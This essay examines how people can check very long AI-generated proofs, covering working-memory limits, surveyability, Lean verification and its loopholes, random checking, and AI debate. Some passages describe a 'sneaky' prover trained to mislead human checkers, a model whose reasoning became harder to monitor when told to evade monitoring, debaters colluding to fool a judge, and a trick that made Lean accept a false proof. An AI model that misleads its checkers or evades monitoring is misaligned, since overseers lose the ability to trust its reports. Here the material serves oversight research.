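People, like models, have a separate limit on how many items they can combine. In *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?* (2005), Halford, Baker and colleagues showed people graphs in which several factors interact. In a three-way interaction, for example, fertiliser might help wheat more than barley, with a larger difference in wet soil. People were slower and less accurate with four factors than with three, and with five they did no better than guessing. The graphs stayed in view throughout, so people weren't failing because they forgot the data.

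By either estimate, a person can manage the narrow argument of 300 steps, because its width is at most 4. At the last step of the wide argument, a reader who has the forty constraints written down can look up any of them, but having them on paper doesn't help much with seeing what they all imply together.

Expertise helps more, because it changes what counts as one item. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon let players look at a position for five seconds and then had them rebuild it. A master placed about 16 pieces correctly and a beginner about 4. When the pieces were arranged randomly, the master's advantage almost disappeared. In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (1980), Ericsson, Chase and Faloon trained a student to repeat 79 digits by grouping them into running times and ages, but his span for letters stayed at about six.

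A number theorist can treat "theta lift" as a single item, while someone unfamiliar with the term has to hold its whole definition in working memory. AI proofs are hard for experts to follow because they draw on so many fields. The first stage of the Riemann proof alone uses theta lifts, Galois representations and Iwasawa theory. Even Alpöge admits to not fully understanding some of the techniques, which come from outside Alpöge's specialty.

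Reading time is the other constraint. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 can each write an answer of up to 128,000 tokens, or about 96,000 words. Reading an answer that long takes about 6 hours and 24 minutes at 250 words a minute, an ordinary speed for prose.

Nobody reads mathematics that fast. If a specialist checks five pages an hour, at 400 words a page, the same answer takes 48 hours and the Yang–Mills proof takes 229, or nearly six working weeks. If the 722 manuscripts from October average 25 pages, like the results from August, they would take one reader about 3,600 hours. Reading Alpöge's code at one line a second would take 201 days without a break.

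Even five pages an hour is optimistic for a difficult proof. Grigori Perelman's proof of the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, released in 2002 and 2003, was only about 70 pages long, but several teams of experts needed about three years to be sure of it.

### Proofs that nobody can survey

Philosophers have argued about such proofs since the 1970s. In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Their proof reduced the problem to well over a thousand configurations, and a computer spent about 1,200 hours checking them.

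Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was something new. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it and be convinced by the reasoning alone, but nobody could do that with the computer's part of this proof. Accepting the theorem therefore meant changing what "proof" means and relying on evidence about how a machine behaves, much as a physicist relies on an instrument.

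Tymoczko compared this to an imaginary community of mathematicians that includes a genius called Simon. At first Simon writes proofs that the others can follow. Later the proofs get too long, and they begin to accept a step because "Simon says" so. Tymoczko granted that there are better reasons to trust a computer than Simon, but he saw the same appeal to authority in both.

Paul Teller replied in *Computer Proof* (1980) that surveyability concerns how people check a proof, not what a proof is. A machine that lets people check longer proofs improves the methods of checking without changing the concept of proof. In *The Four-Color Theorem and Mathematical Proof* (1980), Detlefsen and Luker denied that relying on evidence was new. Anyone who does a long calculation by hand also has to assume, from experience, that they made no slips.

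The classification of finite simple groups supports Detlefsen and Luker. The theorem lists all the building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetries mathematically. About a hundred authors wrote its proof, mostly without computers, in some 500 articles totaling more than 10,000 pages. Specialists could survey each part, but hardly anyone could survey the whole. Daniel Gorenstein, who led the effort, announced in the early 1980s that the proof was complete, but the part on quasithin groups was unfinished. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with a proof of more than 1,200 pages. Readers who divide a long argument among themselves can miss such a gap, whether they are people or models.

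Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, with hundreds of pages of reasoning and extensive computer calculations. After years of work, the journal's referees could not certify the proof as a whole, and Hales turned to formal checking, according to *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* in The Indian Express.

The Riemann proof resembles Tymoczko's story in that Claude has Simon's role. But people accept the theorem because checkers written in different programming languages all passed the proof, not because Claude says it is true. A bug in one checker is unlikely to occur in the others, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out. Teller's view seems to have won on the question of whether the theorem is true.

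A proof can be checked without anyone understanding why the theorem is true. *The Surveyability of Mathematical Proof* (Bassler, 2006) distinguishes local surveyability, the ability to check every step, from global surveyability, the ability to grasp the argument as a whole. Machines can now check every step of a proof of almost any length, but they can't grasp the argument on anyone's behalf. The Fields medallist James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis (International Business Times, *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Terence Tao, also a Fields medallist, compared the achievement to strip-mining and said that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from it (The New Indian Express, *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*). That seems too harsh now that Rubinstein has a 15-step outline, less than two weeks after the release,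 though the outline still falls far short of the whole argument.

### More papers than reviewers can read

STOC, one of the leading conferences in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules substantially for 2027. Its programme committee explains in *STOC 2027* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may submit at most five papers, and each submission must include a video in which an author explains the work. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Both authors and reviewers may use AI.

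In November, the public list showed 1,665 submissions. The committee reports about 800 for the two previous editions, apparently for each one, so the number has roughly doubled despite the limit per author. At three reviews per paper, the conference would need about 5,000 reviews instead of 2,400.

The video tests whether at least one person understands the work, which used to be safe to assume about any paper. It does not establish that the proof is correct. In November, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported a similar proposal from some theory faculty, who want hiring committees to consider no more than three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test how well the candidate understands them.

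The Clay Mathematics Institute awards a Millennium Prize only after a solution has been published, scrutinized for at least two years and generally accepted by mathematicians, and a three-minute run of a proof checker meets none of these requirements.

### Training models to be easy to check

Developers could also train models to write arguments that people can follow. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), using school mathematics problems. They found that training a model only to get the right answer made its solutions harder to check, and people working under a time limit made nearly twice as many mistakes in judging them.

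They then set up a game in which a small model, the verifier, learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, and a larger model, the prover, tried to convince it. The prover earned its reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions when it played the helpful role, and with wrong solutions when it played the sneaky role. The researchers repeated this for several rounds so that the verifier could learn from the sneaky prover's latest solutions. As training went on, people got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although only the small model had judged them during training.

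The helpful prover became clearer, but it gained only about half as much accuracy as a model trained for correctness alone. The training also made the sneaky prover's mistakes harder for people to spot, so the same method can produce a model that misleads its readers. The solutions were only a few lines long, and a longer argument can be clear at every line yet still take too long to read or require readers to keep too many things in mind at once.

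The big proofs of 2026 used a different approach, in which a model finds the proof first and somebody makes it readable later. This doesn't make the search any harder, and Lean can confirm that the rewritten version still proves the same theorem. But Sernau's readable code is four times as long as the compact code. Lean also can't check explanations in ordinary language, so those need careful readers too. Other groups had agents writing such explanations within hours after the Yang–Mills code came out.

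The reasoning that models write for themselves may be getting less legible. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's in tests where the models were told to evade monitoring. OpenAI attributes this to Astra's shorter reasoning and its greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks.

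## Checking an argument without following all of it

To learn what Alpöge's 17.4 million lines of Lean establish about the zeta function, a person can read one line and the definitions it depends on. Computers have checked the rest. A checker with a small memory can also check a large argument in other ways, for example by testing a few random places in a specially written proof, or by having two models argue until they disagree about only one small step. All of these methods still require a person to read something and take something on trust.

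### What a proof assistant checks

Lean turns a proof into one long expression, and a small program called the kernel checks it piece by piece. Only the kernel has to be trustworthy. In the MIT lecture notes *Lean*, Subramanian (2026) says this is why the design suits proofs written by AI.

Step 9 of the earlier proof about *p*² − 1 concludes that (*p* − 1)(*p* + 1) is a multiple of 24 because it is a multiple of both 8 and 3. The step uses the theorem that if *a* and *b* have no common factor, any multiple of both is a multiple of *ab*. The kernel substitutes 8 for *a* and 3 for *b*, then checks that the proof meets each of the theorem's conditions. If an earlier step had shown only a multiple of 4, the theorem would give a multiple of 12, and the kernel would reject step 9. To check the step, the kernel needs only the theorem's statement and the facts the step uses, however long the rest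 of the proof is.

The kernel would reject step 300 of the wide argument as written. The argument's author would have to write out why the forty constraints conflict, in steps small enough for the kernel's rules. Formal proof therefore replaces a wide step with a longer series of narrow ones, which a computer can check in very little time.

### Reading the statement

The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one somebody meant to prove. Suppose a careless translation of the theorem about *p* also requires *p* to be even. No prime above 3 is even, so the new theorem applies to no numbers, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Lean's conventions can also surprise a reader. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0, and dividing by zero gives 0.

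The part of a formal proof that people have to read can be very small. In *Formalizing Carleson's Theorem in Lean*, Becker, de Frutos-Fernández and colleagues (2026) describe a 35,600-line project on when a wave can be rebuilt from simple components. They put the main theorems, and every definition needed to state them, into one 170-line file. As a further test, they derived Carleson's original theorem, which is easy to state, from their much more general one. A badly wrong definition would probably have made that impossible.

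*Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) presented the statement of the Riemann hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, more than a year before the proof. The statement is that if the zeta function is 0 at *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is ½. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), Alpöge's code proves exactly this statement, so nobody could have weakened the statement to make the proof easier.

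When a theorem needs new definitions, specialists have to read those too. AI agents wrote all the code for *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026). The human team and an author of the original paper then read the main theorem and traced its definitions down to Lean's most basic terms.

### Ways around the kernel

A Lean file can compile without proving what it seems to prove, because users can change Lean's notation and add axioms. *AXLE* (2026) therefore compares each proof with a separately written statement and allows only Lean's three standard axioms. Comparator, Lean's own tool for this, works in much the same way.

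In September, the security company Trail of Bits got Lean to accept a nonsensical, few-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Lean's kernel can work through a calculation, or Lean can run it as compiled code, which is faster, and record the result as an extra axiom. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a text function for which the two methods gave different answers. Together, the answers implied that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and any statement can be proved from a contradiction.

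The kernel had no bug, and readers could detect the trick because the list of axioms included a fourth axiom. But some serious proofs also use compiled code. *Exact rational certificates and a Lean formalization of the eleven-variable Vasc inequality* (2026) reports 1,215 axioms of this kind, so its readers have to trust the compiler as well as the kernel.

Independent checkers guard against bugs in the kernel, and anyone can write a new checker and submit it to a public site, according to Lean (2026), a presentation by the language's developers. Two of the checkers that accepted the Riemann proof come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). After so many checks, an error is more likely to be in the definitions than in the checking software, and for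 the Riemann hypothesis even a mistake in the definitions is very unlikely.

### When the paper and the code differ

The Xena Project reported that 45% of OpenAI's October papers came with checkable code, which is roughly 325 manuscripts. The title of its November 2026 post, *...and the proof is checked in Lean*, leaves open whether the code and the paper contain the same proof.

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof of a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The proof factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0, where the original is 1. They asked Astra to write this argument in Lean. Astra found the right factors and returned a correct proof, so the Lean proof does not show whether the argument it was given was valid.

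A model that has to make the code compile keeps revising until Lean accepts it. Lean accepts any valid proof of the theorem, so the accepted proof can differ from the one in the paper. Bastounis and colleagues found such a mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution. To bound a certain function, the paper requires control of four additional derivatives, but the code requires five and uses a different series. The researchers don't claim that the paper is wrong. The theorem holds either way, but a mathematician who borrows the paper's stronger bound can't rely on the Lean code to verify it.

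They also proved that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. That result is about the worst case, so a specialist can still compare one theorem with its translation.

*A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes the formal theorem from the published theorem and from the achievement a company advertises. Woit's complaint about Yang–Mills concerns the gap between the formal theorem and the advertised one. Hindustan Times reported that Kevin Buzzard, who started the Xena Project, told mathematicians in October that AI labs do only one part of the job.

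Models can help with the comparison. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, which uses fixed rules to pick a few Lean statements that might match a theorem in a paper, then a model to judge whether they do. *M2F* (2026) uses model reviewers only to sort statements, because the reviewers may make the same mistakes as the models that wrote the statements. A human expert then checked every textbook theorem in its main test and found none that needed correcting. Models may already translate textbook theorems well, but new research has fewer standard definitions to draw on.

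### Checking a few random places

A single wrong line can invalidate an ordinary proof of 1,000 lines, and someone who checks 20 lines at random will miss it 98% of the time. Computer scientists have found ways to rewrite a proof so that any error affects a large part of it.

We can tell two long lists apart by comparing a single number computed from each. Suppose two lists of 1,000 numbers, all below a million, differ in one entry. We turn each list into a polynomial, so that 3, 8, 9 becomes 3 + 8*x* + 9*x*². We then pick a random whole number *x* from 0 to 1,000,002, evaluate both polynomials, and compare their remainders after division by the prime number 1,000,003. The remainders for two different lists of this length can match for at most 999 values of *x*, so one comparison detects the difference more than 99.9% of the time.

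In a probabilistically checkable proof, the author writes a large table of polynomial values. The checker reads a few entries at random to test the steps of the proof and to confirm that the table actually comes from polynomials. Arora, Lund and colleagues (1998) proved in *Proof Verification and the Hardness of Approximation Problems* that each check needs only a fixed number of bits, however long the proof is. Håstad (2001) reduced that number to three, with a check that passes a false proof just over half the time. Twenty such checks read 60 bits and pass a false proof about once in a million attempts.

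An interactive proof replaces the table with a conversation between a prover and a checker. Suppose the prover claims to know the sum of a formula over all of the roughly one billion settings of 30 yes-or-no variables. In each of 30 rounds, the prover sends a short polynomial that accounts for one variable. The checker tests it against the previous claim and replies with a random number for that variable. At the end, the checker works out the formula once, using those random numbers. Shamir (1992) proved that such conversations can settle any yes-or-no question that a computer can answer using memory that grows as a fixed power of the question's length.

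The person has to trust that the prover couldn't predict the random choices, and still has to read the statement being proved. These methods also require an argument in which a fixed rule determines whether each step is valid, because otherwise there is nothing to encode. But a proof assistant can usually check a proof in that form directly. A reader of the blog Computational Complexity (2026) commented that Lean had made this theory obsolete for checking proofs. That seems right in practice, since one checker processed the entire Riemann proof in about three minutes.

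### Letting two models argue

Debate can also work when no fixed rule decides the last step, because a human judge decides who was right. *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method, in which two models defend opposite answers and challenge each other's claims.

Suppose model A claims that the warehouse ledger has 1,040 ins among its 2,000 lines, and model B disagrees. A gives a subtotal for each half, say 530 and 510. B picks the half it thinks is wrong, and A splits that half in the same way. After eleven rounds they disagree about a single line. The judge checks the eleven small sums and reads that line. If A's total was wrong, at least one subtotal was wrong in every round, so B could trace the error to a single line. If the total was right, A could defend it by giving correct subtotals.

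With perfect debaters, debate covers the same wide range of questions as Shamir's interactive proofs. But the original result assumed that the honest debater could do an unrealistic amount of computation. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which the honest debater needs only a practical amount, even against an opponent with vastly more. The number of human judgments these versions require doesn't grow with the length of the argument. If those judgments are partly random, the judge needs more of them when small shifts in their probabilities could change the conclusion.

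The judge has to trust that at least one debater will expose the other's mistakes. Two models that tended to miss the same mistakes, or that cooperated, could mislead the judge without either objecting. In the ledger example, B also had to be able to find which half was wrong.

### Flaws that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes, 2020) describes what happens when the honest debater can't find the false step in an argument. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, and divides this into 100 subclaims, each stating that no factor lies in a particular range. The number is the product of two huge primes. The honest debater can use a fast test to show that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no publicly known method could find them in a reasonable time. If the honest debater picks a range at random, it has about a 1% chance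 of picking the false subclaim.

In this case the honest debater could show the judge the fast test, but many questions have no such independent argument. The judge also cannot reject every long argument in which neither side can locate a flaw, because correct arguments can look the same.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras replied in 2025 with *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model, the prover, still divides its claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only has to give each subclaim a probability, not find the false one. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

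In the example, the estimator could give every subclaim a 99% probability of being true. If the subclaims were independent, the probability that all 100 hold would be 37%, so these estimates don't establish that the number is prime. To win, the prover would have to show that particular estimates are too low, and it can't do this for enough of them unless it knows roughly where the factors are. The two models therefore face equally hard tasks.

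The guarantee holds only for stable arguments, in which small changes to the probabilities of the subclaims don't change the conclusion. A chain of 100 necessary steps isn't stable, since lowering the probability of each step from 100% to 99% lowers the probability of the conclusion to 37%. An honest prover would need a stable argument, perhaps one with several independent lines of support, and nobody knows how many important questions have such an argument.

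### Experiments with judges

Most tests of debate have used questions about short stories that the judge isn't allowed to read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people argued for opposite answers and quoted from the story. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% when they questioned a single expert who might be arguing for the wrong answer.

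In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models debated and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges were right 88% of the time, up from 60% without help. Weaker models acting as judges were right 76% of the time, up from 48%.

Debate seems to help less when the judge already has all the information. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, added mathematics, programming and logic questions. Debate usually beat a single adviser. It also beat a judge working alone when only the debaters could read the text, but on the other tasks that comparison gave mixed results. Debate was more reliable at making up for text the judge couldn't read than for the judge's limited ability to combine information.

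In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had people with strong opinions judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. The judges were 4 to 10 percentage points more accurate after a debate than after talking to a single AI adviser. All these experiments used claims with known answers and fairly short debates. They don't show what would happen with an argument of 300 steps, or with a flaw that neither side could find.

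A model can also help in a simpler way, by listing possible mistakes for a person to look into. In *Self-critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues found that people given such a list noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues found that people preferred a model's criticism of faulty code to a human reviewer's 63% of the time, though the model also reported bugs that didn't exist.

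Criticism needs checking against the original too. According to Sienicki and Sienicki, an early audit of one of OpenAI's August proofs reported a serious error in a formula about the probability of failure. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, which changed its meaning from failure to success. The criticism was correct for the altered formula, and the auditors withdrew it once they looked at the typeset page.

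### A proof, a trial and a traffic plan

A reader might want to check a formal proof, a 300-page report on a drug trial with 2,000 patients, or an argument that a city should close its centre to cars.

| Method | Formal proof | Drug trial | Traffic plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof assistant | checks every step | checks the mathematics behind the statistics | checks very little |
| Random checks | work if somebody rewrites the proof | find widespread errors in patient records, but rarely a single one | can test the sources, but not how the argument weighs them |
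| Debate | can end at one step | can end at one passage, calculation or record | may end at a difference in values |

For the formal proof, a person's limits matter more than a model's. Models have already written proofs far longer than their context windows, and the kernel can check a proof regardless of its length. A person still has to understand the statement, which is easy for the Riemann hypothesis and hard for Yang–Mills theory.

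The trial report would take up about 200,000 tokens, which fits in a large context window. A model can recalculate the results and compare the conclusions with the tables. The number of contradictions it finds depends on its effective working memory, because the conflicting statements may be a hundred pages apart. A person can then look up each contradiction. But however much memory the model has, it can't tell from the report alone whether the patients' records are true, so somebody has to inspect the records themselves. A random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one false record if 5% of them are false, but only a 3% chance if just one of the 2,000 is.

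The lack of a formal standard matters most for the traffic plan. Suppose the case rests on forty considerations, including air quality, shop revenue and access for disabled people. Both a model and a person would have trouble weighing them all at once, but a larger memory wouldn't settle the matter. The ledger debate worked because subtotals add up to a total by a rule that both sides accept. The traffic plan has no such rule, so the judge could find that the forecast for shop revenue is wrong and still not know whether the city should close its centre to cars.
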